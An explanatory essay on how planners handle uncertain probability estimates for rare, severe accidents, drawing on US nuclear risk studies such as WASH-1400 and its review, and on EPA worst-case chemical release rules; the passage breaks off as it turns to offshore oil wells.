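# Emergency Planning with Uncertain Estimates of Rare, Severe Accidents

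## What an emergency plan takes from a risk estimate

An emergency plan for a hazardous installation is a written agreement about who will do what, where and how quickly if an accident starts to threaten people outside. Operators and public authorities write such plans for nuclear reactors, chemical works and oil wells, and the same task now arises for advanced AI systems. The accidents that matter most to planners are usually very unlikely and very harmful, and analysts call the risk from them tail risk. Because there are few or no past cases, analysts have to estimate the probability with a model, which may be wrong by a large factor. Planners have to write the plan before that uncertainty is resolved.

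The fullest record of how planners have dealt with uncertain risk estimates comes from nuclear power in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, and state and local governments carry out most of the emergency response outside the plant site.

### How analysts build the probability

The usual method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the probabilities and consequences of accidents from models of how a system's parts fail. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, an introductory page for the public, describes how analysts start from an initiating event, such as a leak in a cooling pipe. They then draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system or an operator's action might work or fail. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core.

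An NRC training course, *Risk-Informed Regulation for Technical Staff*, uses a small leak as its example. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that such a leak occurs once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation, and that the reactor shuts down as it should. Three branches remain. High-pressure pumps must inject water, and they fail once in 100 demands. If they fail, operators must lower the pressure in the reactor, which they fail to do one time in 10. If they succeed, low-pressure pumps can take over, and these fail once in 50 demands. Two sequences damage the core:

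- The high-pressure pumps fail and the operators do not lower the pressure: 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 per year.
- The high-pressure pumps fail, the operators lower the pressure, and the low-pressure pumps fail: 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.00000018 per year.

Together they come to 0.00000118, or about one chance in 850,000 per year. Analysts repeat this calculation for every initiating event they have thought of and add the results to get the core damage frequency.

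The figure of one failure in 100 for the high-pressure system comes from a fault tree, in which analysts work backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails once in 20 demands. Both then fail once in 400 demands. A single valve that serves both pumps jams three times in 400. In total, the system fails about four times in 400 demands, or one in 100.

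All of this is a Level 1 PRA. At Level 2, analysts model how the containment (the strong building around the reactor) would hold up after core damage and how much radioactive material would escape. At Level 3, they add weather, population and evacuation to estimate injuries, cancers and contaminated land. Emergency planners get most of what they need from Levels 2 and 3.

### What the error range leaves out

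*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) separates chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Chance determines whether a pump starts on a given morning, but doubt about whether its failure rate is really one in 20 comes from lack of knowledge, which more test data would reduce. The result of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a probability, so it already expresses chance, and arguments about whether to believe it are about epistemic uncertainty.

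Drouin and colleagues sort gaps in knowledge by where they arise. Analysts may be unsure of an input, such as a failure rate. Mature methods let them give each input a range of values, carry the ranges through the calculation and report an error range on the result. Analysts may also be unsure which model is right. For example, nobody fully agreed on how the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps behave after they lose cooling. Analysts usually choose one model and see how much the result changes under another. Only a few studies have given the rival models weights and included them in the range. Finally, the PRA may be incomplete. It may have a gap that analysts know about, such as a missing analysis of earthquakes or of accidents during shutdown, or it may omit a failure that nobody has recognised.

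The invented example has such a gap. Multiplying one in 20 by one in 20 is right only if the two pumps fail independently. Suppose a maintenance mistake disables both pumps once in 100 demands. The high-pressure system then fails about once in 50 demands instead of once in 100, and the core damage frequency from this leak doubles. An analyst could put a careful error range around each pump's failure rate and still miss this, because the error is in the tree's structure and the range covers only the numbers fed into it.

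Unquantified uncertainty is doubt about an estimate that the stated error range does not cover, such as doubt over whether the estimate omits a type of accident or relies on a wrong model. Analysts can sometimes calculate an upper bound for the gaps they know about. Drouin and colleagues concede that no analysis is adequate for failure mechanisms that nobody has recognised, and they fall back on safety margins, layers of protection and monitoring. The NRC has counted emergency response capability, along with safe design and containment, among the layers that protect the public from extremely improbable accidents. Part of the reason for having an emergency plan is therefore that the risk estimate may be wrong in ways that analysts could not quantify.

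### What has to be settled beforehand

In 1976 an association of state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the most severe accident its members should plan for. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency responded two years later with *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans*. In it, Collins, Grimes and Galpin (1978) declined to name a single accident, arguing that accidents differ too much in the nature and degree of their consequences. They instead offered a planning basis, a set of assumptions about the reach, timing and kind of harm from which officials could write a plan.

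Collins and colleagues treated distance as the most important of these. Officials need to know the area before they can tell which people might have to move, which authorities are responsible for them and how to reach those authorities. They proposed an emergency planning zone, an area around the plant in which officials prepare protective actions in advance, and set its radius at about ten miles for exposure to the passing plume.

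Timing decides which actions are possible at all. By their account a release might begin anywhere from half an hour to a day after the start of an accident, and the plume might then take one to four hours to travel ten miles. Half an hour is not long enough for officials to meet and work out who is in charge. Smith (2023), in *Planning Basis for Radiological Emergency Preparedness*, lists the rules that followed from this: a plant's operators must be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes and notify state and local authorities within another 15, and the public warning system should be able to do its first work in about 15 more. End to end that makes 45 minutes, which is longer than the shortest warning in the 1978 range, although the plume still has to travel. (Smith adds that later accident studies found more time than planners had once supposed.)

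The kind of harm determines which instruments and protective actions a plan needs. People can shelter or leave to avoid a passing radioactive cloud. To keep radioactive iodine out of milk, farmers may have to put their cows on stored feed, even tens of miles from the accident.

A plan also needs a trigger for action. For radiation, this is the protective action guide, the projected dose at which officials should start an action such as evacuation. In 1978 it was 1 to 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body. Collins and colleagues stressed that the guide neither defines an acceptable dose nor guarantees that nobody will receive more. Someone must also order the action. In the arrangement Smith describes, plant staff recommend an action to outside authorities, who decide on it and carry it out.

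Many decisions can wait until an accident happens. For example, the wind will determine which part of the zone needs help. Beyond the zone, Collins and colleagues expected officials to improvise, using the same considerations as inside it. They advised against special fallout shelters, stocks of protective equipment for the public and exercises involving the public. They granted that officials would reduce exposures somewhat even without a plan, as they had in large chemical releases and dam failures. The reason to plan is therefore to prepare what nobody can improvise in half an hour, chiefly the warning system and the agreement on who may order what.

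### Which parts depend on the probability

An absolute probability is the chance per year that an accident happens and has a certain consequence. A conditional probability is the chance of that consequence once the accident has happened. Planners mostly use conditional probabilities, and the 1978 figures show why this helps.

Collins and colleagues took their numbers from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 PRA of US reactors. It estimated the probability of a core melt at 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. Given a core melt, there was about a 30% chance that doses ten miles away would exceed the protective action guides. The probability of both was therefore 1.5 in 100,000 per reactor per year, or about one in 67,000 (the task force's report gives one in 50,000, apparently a rounding error). If core melts are actually ten times as frequent as estimated, the absolute probability rises to 1.5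 in 10,000, but the 30% does not change, and neither does any distance a planner derived from it.

The 30% is an average over very different core melts. In some, the molten fuel goes down through the floor of the containment, and doses above the guides rarely reach past ten miles. In others, the containment bursts and releases a large part of its contents to the air. If the analysts misjudged the relative likelihood of these melts, the 30% is wrong. It also depends on their weather model, in which the wind blew in one direction throughout. Because the 30% is a conditional probability, it is protected against only one error, a mistake in the overall frequency of accidents, which is the number people dispute most. Collins and colleagues called their source only the best one available on the *relative* likelihood of large releases once a core has melted.

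The table sorts the elements of a plan by what would change if every kind of severe accident were ten times as likely as estimated.

| Element | What it rests on | Change if accidents are ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Area | How far dangerous doses reach after a release | None, except where planners used probability to leave out extreme releases |
| Time available | How fast accidents develop and plumes travel | None |
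| Kind of harm | Which materials escape, and how they reach people | None |
| Trigger for action | Effects of radiation on health | None |
| Who acts | Law and organisation | None |
| Which extreme accidents to leave out | Absolute probability | Fewer left out |
| How much to spend | Absolute probability, and the harm a plan would avert | More spending justified |

The area, the time and the kind of harm to plan for depend on an accident's consequences. The trigger and the chain of command depend on neither the consequences nor the probability of a particular accident, so officials can settle them while experts are still debating the risk. Planners need the absolute probability only to decide how extreme an event to include and how much to spend. Collins and colleagues described their method as based on consequences and "tempered by probability considerations".

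### Planning for the case in which prevention has failed

Designers and licensing officials use probability differently, to decide which accidents a plant must be able to withstand and which are too improbable to need specific provision in its design. In 1978 the NRC called the second group "Class 9" accidents, and it included core melts. According to the NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, regulators mostly tried to make such accidents less likely, and emergency planning was one of the few direct requirements for coping with one.

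A designer, then, can set an accident aside if its probability is low enough. An emergency planner assumes that the core has melted, however unlikely that was, and has to know what people outside the plant could do and whether it would help. Collins and colleagues cite calculations in which projected early deaths and injuries fell to roughly zero at every distance if people began to evacuate within an hour, even after a very large release. This result comes from a model that assumes nearly everyone leaves. But the benefit of evacuating, whatever its true size, does not depend on how likely the accident was.

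Planners did not treat other hazards in order of probability either. Collins and colleagues judged severe reactor accidents at least 100 times less likely than the hurricanes and severe tornadoes that called for an emergency response, but they recommended planning for reactors anyway, as a matter of "prudence rather than necessity". They found no explicit requirement to plan for floods, although the government had mapped floods as rare as the worst in a century. Nearly twenty years later, NRC (1997) considered whether safer reactors could have smaller plans, and listed as still unresolved the probability level, "if any", below which planners could ignore an accident.

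If a low probability is no reason to leave an accident out of a plan, a planner could keep adding worse accidents forever. Collins and colleagues recognized this problem and identified the two extremes of the planning range, both of which are mistakes that people make.

One mistake is to plan for nothing because the estimated probability is small. This treats the estimate as known when it has a large, unquantified uncertainty, and it ignores the number of reactors. The task force expected US plants to accumulate about 500 reactor-years of operation within a few years. At 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country over that period would be 1 in 40, even though the same rate made the accident look negligible at any single plant. The accident at Three Mile Island, in which part of a core melted, came about three months after the report.

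Planners can also err by preparing for the worst imaginable accident because people doubt the estimate. Doubt means that the true probability could be higher or lower. It is not evidence for any particular catastrophe, and planners could always imagine a worse one. Planning for the worst can also do harm. After the largest releases, doses might exceed the protective action guides very far from the plant, but lethal doses would occur only much closer to it. Collins and colleagues therefore wanted officials to put their resources into the nearer areas first. A plan that covered the full distance would spread the same police and buses into areas more than about ten miles away, where the choice between sheltering and evacuating made little difference to early deaths.

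In a 1983 ruling that Smith quotes, the NRC's commissioners likewise said that the rules require a core of planning with enough flexibility to respond to a worse accident, but not resources for "every possible accident that can be imagined". Collins and colleagues had proposed a way to check for that flexibility. Officials would use the characteristics of the most extreme releases to judge whether a plan written for smaller accidents could be expanded to meet them, with federal help if necessary. They would not write a specific plan for those releases.

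## Checking whether a tail-risk estimate can be trusted

Collins and colleagues' figure of 5 in 100,000 comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Before that study, officials had little to go on except opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, relied on a poll of experts in 1957. The commission put the chance of a disastrous reactor accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

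Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years with about 60 people trying to calculate the probability of a severe reactor accident. They drew event trees and fault trees for two plants, Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2, and extended the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. They estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They allowed for an error of a factor of 5 either way, so the range was 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. For all 100 reactors together, the estimate was 1 in 200 per year.

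Critics disputed these figures, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had taken no part in the dispute. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They reached these conclusions by examining the study's data, assumptions and openness to review, and a planner can examine any other estimate in the same way.

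### The failure data

Every branch of an event tree needs a failure rate. For the rates that most affect the result, a reviewer should ask how many failures the analysts had seen and whether those failures happened in conditions like those of an accident.

Rasmussen's team had too few reactor failures to work with, so they borrowed data from other industries and filled the remaining gaps with engineers' judgement. Lewis and colleagues defended both practices. They argued that experienced people can be good at judging odds, as in horse racing, where the final odds match the results closely over the long run. But they criticized the team for sometimes deriving a whole probability distribution from a few data points, and for not carrying all the resulting uncertainty through to its final estimates. There was no experience of failure for the steel vessel that holds the core, so there was no way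 to check the engineers' judgement about it.

A formula can make thin data look better than they are. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many of a reactor's safety systems. The last four valves that kept the pressure low failed after five and a half hours, when their shared supply of compressed air ran out. Rasmussen's team wanted to know how likely the valves had been to fail sooner, when the reactor was boiling off its water faster. They assumed that such valves fail at random, after five and a half hours on average, and calculated a 63% chance of earlier failure. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

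The data also have to fit the plant. The team extended its results from two plants to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty that added. One of the two, Peach Bottom, had an automatic pump shutoff that many US reactors lacked in 1975. For one type of accident, this device cut the calculated probability of a core melt by a factor of 10.

### Failures with a common cause

In the invented two-pump example, a shared maintenance mistake doubled the core damage frequency. A real plant has many such links between failures, and Rasmussen's team handled some of them with a shortcut that became the most disputed mathematics in the study.

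They needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. The team calculated two bounds:

- If the rods fail independently, the chance is 1 in 10,000 multiplied by itself three times, or one in a trillion.
- If one rod failure in every 100 has a cause that stops all the rods, the chance is 1 in 10,000 × 1 in 100, or one in a million.

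They then took the square root of the product of the two bounds, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average of the same bounds is about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to prefer the square root and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They also thought the lower bound was absurd, because it assumed that rods never fail together. The single figure of one in a billion did not reflect the millionfold gap between the bounds, so the final error range left out that uncertainty.

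Operating experience offered a rough check on this kind of modelling. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, the entire shutdown system failed to work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign operation. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the system would be unavailable about 6 of every 100,000 times a reactor needed it. This rate is four to five times the study's estimate for the shutdown system. Although one failure is weak evidence, it does provide some information about the reliability of the whole system.

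The reviewers doubted that analysts could ever trace every shared cause through the trees. They put more trust in defending plants against the events that start such failures, which are few enough to list: fires, earthquakes, floods, storms, explosions, large electrical failures, human error and acts of violence. Someone checking an estimate can ask which parts the analysts assumed to be independent, and how much the result changes if one failure in 100 has a shared cause.

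### Accident types that the analysts left out

Rasmussen's team acknowledged they could not prove they had included every accident, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues agreed that complete coverage is impossible in principle, but disagreed among themselves about whether the study had missed anything that would at least double the risk. Some members thought unidentified accidents might multiply the risk by a small number, but not by ten. They noted that nobody had found such an accident in the three years since publication. Frank von Hippel, a physicist and critic of the study, doubted that anyone could add up known and unknown accidents in such a complex machine and be highly confident of the total.

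All seven were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes contributed as little as the study claimed. They said the study did not identify fire as an important cause of accidents, even though the fire at Browns Ferry was the most serious accident at a US commercial reactor up to then.

The earthquake estimate shows how analysts can set aside a class of accidents after a short calculation. In the 1974 draft, the team put the chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design allowed for at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year, and the chance that such an earthquake would cause a core melt at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. The combined chance was therefore between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million per year. This looked small compared with the study's core-melt frequency of 1 in 20,000, so the team did not analyse earthquakes further. Regulatory staff of the Atomic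 Energy Commission (1974) reviewed the draft and called this treatment too shallow to justify its conclusion. They named severe earthquakes, and the sudden ejection of a control rod in one type of reactor, as omissions that could change the results. Even so, they believed the study's core-melt frequency was substantially higher than the real one, because the team had made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere.

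Later work found failures that Rasmussen's team had not fully recognised. These included leaking pump seals and hidden dependencies between systems, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed in NUREG-1150, a study of five plants. Experience over the same period also revealed new ways for operators to recover from an accident, so not all the omissions had made the original estimate too low.

Another way to look for omissions is to compare the analysts' assumptions with plant records. Lochbaum (2000) did this for later risk studies of US plants in *Failing the Grade*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry. The studies assumed that plants always met the safety rules, but plant owners were reporting more than a thousand violations a year. These reports show that the assumption was false, but not how wrong the risk estimates were, because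 a violation does not necessarily make an accident more likely. The studies also left out the pools in which plants store used fuel.

### What people do during an accident

Operators can make an accident worse by misreading it or switching off the wrong equipment, or they can save the plant by improvising. At Browns Ferry, someone started a fire by mistake and the staff were slow to use water on it, but they found ways to keep the reactor cool until they had repaired the valves.

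Analysts find it hard to include operators' actions, whether helpful or harmful. An event tree has a branch for an action the analyst expects, with a probability of error, but none for an action an operator improvises during the accident. The trees of the 1970s also poorly represented actions that help only if people take them within a certain time. Lewis and colleagues thought the study had quite likely underrated operators' ability to bring accidents under control, but might also have missed sequences in which human error did serious harm. They could not tell which effect was larger. They acknowledged that none of the seven of them was a specialist in human behaviour, and the experts they consulted thought the study's team had done well with weak data.

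Human action is therefore a reason to widen an estimate's error range, but planners can't tell from it whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Whether outsiders can follow the calculation

Rasmussen's team received about 90 letters of comment on their draft. Lewis and colleagues still called the peer review inadequate, largely because outsiders could not follow a calculation from beginning to end. The final report was nearly a foot thick, and it did not clearly separate measured failure rates from judgements and models. They also found that the executive summary, by far its most widely read part, did not describe the contents properly or give enough weight to the uncertainties. (The review was not immune to misreading either. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978), a staff member reported that his colleagues could not agree on what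 it said.)

The team published medians, but some readers took them for means. How far the mean is from the median depends on the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. For the bell curve on a logarithmic scale that the team used, an error factor of 5 makes the mean 1.6 times the median, and an error factor of 20 makes it more than five times the median. An analyst who understates the error range therefore also understates the mean, even if the median is right. This matters to anyone who multiplies a probability by the harm to decide what a precaution is worth.

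Reviewers can also compare two teams' results for the same design. Lochbaum found that the owners of the twin plants Callaway, in Missouri, and Wolf Creek, in Kansas, gave estimates that differed by a factor of 10 to 20 for the chance that some events would damage the core. Watts Bar in Tennessee was first estimated to be 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah, which has the same design and owner. Recalculation reduced the gap to a factor of 2. Differences in site and equipment might explain part of such gaps, but a reviewer should not accept a stated error factor of 5 when analysts' estimates for near-identical plants differ by more than that.

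### Was the estimate too high or too low?

Lewis and colleagues found errors in both directions and could not tell which were larger. The weak treatment of common causes probably pushed the estimate down. Pessimistic assumptions carried over from licensing pushed it up, as did the lack of credit for what operators can do. The reviewers thought the stated error factor of 5 was too small but could not produce a better one in the time they had. They advised against using the absolute probabilities uncritically for regulation or public policy. The NRC's commissioners accepted these findings in early 1979.

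The reviewers nevertheless considered the study's method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely wherever there were enough data. They credited the team with working out how accidents unfold and with producing the most complete picture of reactor accident probabilities then available. They were most positive about the study's findings on the relative importance of different accidents. It had identified small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down) as important contributors to the risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC had not adjusted its research and regulation to match. This partly supports Collins and colleagues, who relied mainly on the study's relative and conditional probabilities.

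Science Applications, a consulting firm, estimated the size of the errors for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US electricity industry, by comparing the Lewis review with earlier reviews. It concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and could not be too low by more than a factor of 4. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. The error factor of 5 becomes 65 if the 13 applies to each side of the estimate, or about 18 if it applies to the whole range from bottom to top.

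The industry's consultants and the independent reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could tell if the estimate was too high or too low, but both found the error range much too narrow. The industry had an interest in showing that reactors were safer than the study claimed, but no obvious interest in showing that the uncertainty was larger, so its consultants' finding about the error range is more persuasive than their finding about the direction of the error.

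### Comparing the estimate with experience

Reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. Rasmussen's team considered this significant, but it was very weak evidence that melts were as rare as 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of melts in 200 reactor-years is 0.01. Even if melts were ten times as frequent, there would have been a 90% chance of seeing none.

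A record with no accidents can give only an upper limit on the accident rate. If an accident has not happened in N reactor-years, its rate is probably below 3/N per reactor-year, because at a higher rate there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing one. For 659 reactor-years the limit is about 1 in 220, or about 90 times the study's estimate. Any claim that the rate is below this limit depends on the calculation, and von Hippel doubted that analysts could be confident about rates that low.

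The first core melt in a large commercial reactor occurred on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's rate gives 0.025 expected core melts over the 500 reactor-years that Collins and colleagues considered, compared with the one that had occurred.

A single accident gives only a rough estimate of the accident rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, one accident in 500 reactor-years is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 per reactor-year, and the study's estimate is at the very bottom of that range. Ending the count at an accident also tends to overstate the rate, because the accident prompted the count.

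The accident should still have changed people's minds. Suppose someone had thought the study's figure was four times as likely to be right as to be ten times too low. The probability of one core melt in 500 reactor-years is 2.4% at the study's rate and 19% at the higher rate, about eight times as high. After the accident, that person should consider the higher rate twice as likely as the study's.

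Three Mile Island also tested the study's account of how accidents happen, which proved more accurate. A disturbance led to a small leak through a stuck valve, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified these types of event as important. In 1983 Robert Bernero, an NRC official quoted by Lochbaum, said that the nuclear community had concentrated on using such analyses to set safety goals and had neglected uses that "had anticipated a TMI-type event".

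Reactors around the world have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, over which the study's rate would give one core melt. The usual count is three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five. The observed rate is therefore between about 1 in 6,700 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, or three to five times the estimate. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would still be about 8%.

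The result depends on what one counts. One tsunami caused all three reactor failures at Fukushima, so the five melts carry the statistical weight of only three accidents. Rasmussen's team never studied reactors of Chernobyl's design. Fuel had also melted in some early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, and including them raises the rate. People also disagree about which operating years to include. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, a 1981 article in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the estimate with three sets of experience, one of which included the US Navy's reactors, and concluded that the core-melt probability could not be an underestimate. Lewis and colleagues had doubted that the Navy's 2,000 reactor-years applied to commercial plants. Adding them to the 659 would have lowered the upper limit from 1 in 220 to about 1 in 890. In 1981 engineers had also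 not yet looked inside the reactor at Three Mile Island, so they did not know that about half of its core had melted.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Experience is a useful check on a probability of 1 in 20,000 once there are thousands of reactor-years to count. For a probability of one in a million or less there may never be enough. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a different kind of check for such cases. They observe that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability of the event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The argument may fail because of a flaw in the theory, a flaw in the model or a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then:

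P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The expert's figure is P(X|A), the probability of the accident if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the accident's probability is one in a thousand if it is flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.000001 × 0.99, or about 1 in a million. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the expert has made a mistake.

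Ord and colleagues distinguish the chance that an argument is flawed from uncertainty about its inputs or the choice of model. An analyst who tries a range of failure rates or a second model is still relying on an argument that might be wrong as a whole. Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people feared it could produce a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist put the probability of such a disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw would add 10⁻¹⁸ to the probability of disaster, and the calculated figure would make no practical difference to the total.

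The second term is a guess, because nobody can measure the probability of an accident if the argument is wrong in some unknown way. The total therefore depends heavily on what one assumes. The table gives this total, in chances per million, for a calculated probability of one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Accident probability if flawed: 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
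|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 11 | 101 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 101 | 1,001 |

The results differ by a factor of about 1,000, and anyone could get a high number by assuming a high enough probability in the right-hand column, so the formula is a poor way to produce a replacement estimate. For reactors, operating experience at least limits how high the guess can go, since accidents that happened once every 100 reactor-years would have shown up long ago, but a new technology has no such record.

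The formula is more useful for working out how reliable an argument would have to be. If a flaw would mean that the probability of an accident is really 1 in 1,000, a calculated probability of 1 in a million is right to within a factor of 2 only if the chance of a flaw is no more than about 1 in 1,000. A reviewer has no grounds for that much confidence after finding an arbitrary square root, a missing class of earthquakes and a calculation that outsiders cannot follow.

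The same assumptions hardly affect a larger estimate. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of an accident at 5 in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and the probability is 1 in 1,000 if it is, the overall probability rises only to about 6 in 100,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a rough threshold of this kind in NUREG-1150, advising readers to view core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year with caution because of what the analyses might have missed. Very small estimates, such as the study's one in a million per year for a reactor accident that kills 1,000 people, are therefore the most exposed to this problem, and they are also the ones a planner would most like to use to justify leaving an accident out of the plan.

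## Choosing the event to plan for

A planner who distrusts a very small probability still has to decide which accident to prepare for. Many governments use a fixed planning assumption, an event or size of event that planners take as given, whatever its exact probability. A regulator can prescribe the event, an operator can calculate it, experts can agree on one that seems reasonable, or a government can issue a set of standard scenarios. For US reactors, Collins and colleagues worked from a spectrum of accidents instead of a fixed assumption.

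All of these methods still rely on judgements about probability. Someone has to decide which events are too unlikely to include, and usually writes that decision into a definition, where people who later use the plan may not notice it.

### A worst case that the regulator prescribes

US plants that hold more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The rule, *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (Title 40, Part 68 of the eCFR, the government's online Code of Federal Regulations), requires every such plant to analyse a worst-case release. This is the release of the largest quantity from a failed vessel or pipe that gives the greatest distance to an "endpoint", a level of harm set by EPA. The endpoint is a listed concentration in air for toxic chemicals and, for explosions, a pressure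 of 1 pound per square inch, roughly enough to shatter windows and damage houses.

For a toxic gas, the operator works through these steps:

- Find the greatest amount that any single vessel or pipe holds.
- Assume that all of it escapes as gas, at ground level, over 10 minutes.
- Assume a wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air (class F on the scale that meteorologists use, typical of calm, clear nights), so that the gas stays concentrated.
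- Calculate how far the gas travels before it thins out to the endpoint, draw a circle of that radius around the plant, and estimate how many people live inside it.

A tank holding 90 tonnes of chlorine would therefore release 9 tonnes a minute, and the front of the cloud would take about 11 minutes to travel a kilometre. For a toxic liquid, the operator assumes that the whole tank spills at once and spreads into a pool one centimetre deep, so 10 cubic metres would cover 1,000 square metres.

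The operator may count passive protection, such as a wall around the tank, if it would survive the accident. Alarms, sprinklers and automatic valves do not count, because they need power or people to work.

All but the least hazardous plants must also analyse milder accidents, which EPA calls alternative release scenarios. They need at least one for each toxic substance and one to cover all their flammable substances. An alternative scenario must be more likely than the worst case and must reach an endpoint outside the plant, unless no such scenario exists. EPA suggests split hoses, leaking valves and overfilled tanks. For these scenarios, the operator may assume typical weather and may count sprinklers and valves that would still work. Local fire services can probably make more practical use of an alternative scenario than of the worst case, but the requirement that it be more likely than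 the worst case excludes almost nothing, so an operator can easily choose a mild one.

Operators do not have to state a probability anywhere in this analysis. EPA made the probability judgements itself when it wrote the definitions:

- **Only one vessel fails.** Even when a closed valve connects two vessels, EPA tells operators not to add their contents together. An earthquake or a fire could break both. EPA itself later had doubts. According to Primatech, a consultancy, the agency asked for comments on whether the single largest vessel misses the true worst case at sites that store many small containers together.
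- **Passive protection always works and active protection never does.** Both are simplifications, and the second is very pessimistic.
- **Staff follow the rules.** If a written procedure limits a tank to half its capacity, the operator counts half. The violations that Lochbaum counted at nuclear plants are a reason to be wary of this.
- **Weather that has not occurred in three years will not occur.** An operator may use milder conditions if local records show that the prescribed ones never arose in that time. But conditions that arise once a year on average have about a 5% chance of not appearing in three years.

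Because EPA makes these choices once for everyone, individual plants don't have to argue about probability. A reviewer can check the result without a probabilistic risk assessment, and a fire chief can compare two plants directly. The result also affects which legal requirements apply. A plant qualifies for the lightest ones if its worst-case circle reaches no homes or other public places, it has had no accident with serious effects outside the plant in five years, and it has coordinated its response with local services.

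The method has also lasted. EPA wrote the section on worst-case releases in 1996 and last amended it in 1999. Its rules on preventing accidents have been much less stable. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) recounts how the agency tightened them in 2017, loosened them in 2019 and tightened them again in 2024. In February 2026, the agency proposed to undo much of the 2024 version. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), covers 16 topics, including outside audits and emergency exercises, but not the worst-case analysis. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final rule late in the year and that plants should follow the existing requirements until then.

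The drawback of this uniformity is that the worst case contains almost no information about likelihood. A well-run plant and a badly run one with the same tank in the same surroundings get the same circle. An operator that replaces one tank with two half-sized ones roughly halves its worst-case quantity, although it now has twice as many tanks that can leak. The method also covers only the substances on EPA's list. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The depot's risk management plan dealt with ammonia gas, but the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which was not on the list.

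### A worst case that the operator calculates

Oil wells vary more than chlorine tanks do. The contents of an underground reservoir have to be estimated, and the company drilling into it usually knows the most about it. US regulators therefore give offshore operators a formula for the worst-case discharge and leave them to supply the numbers that go into it.

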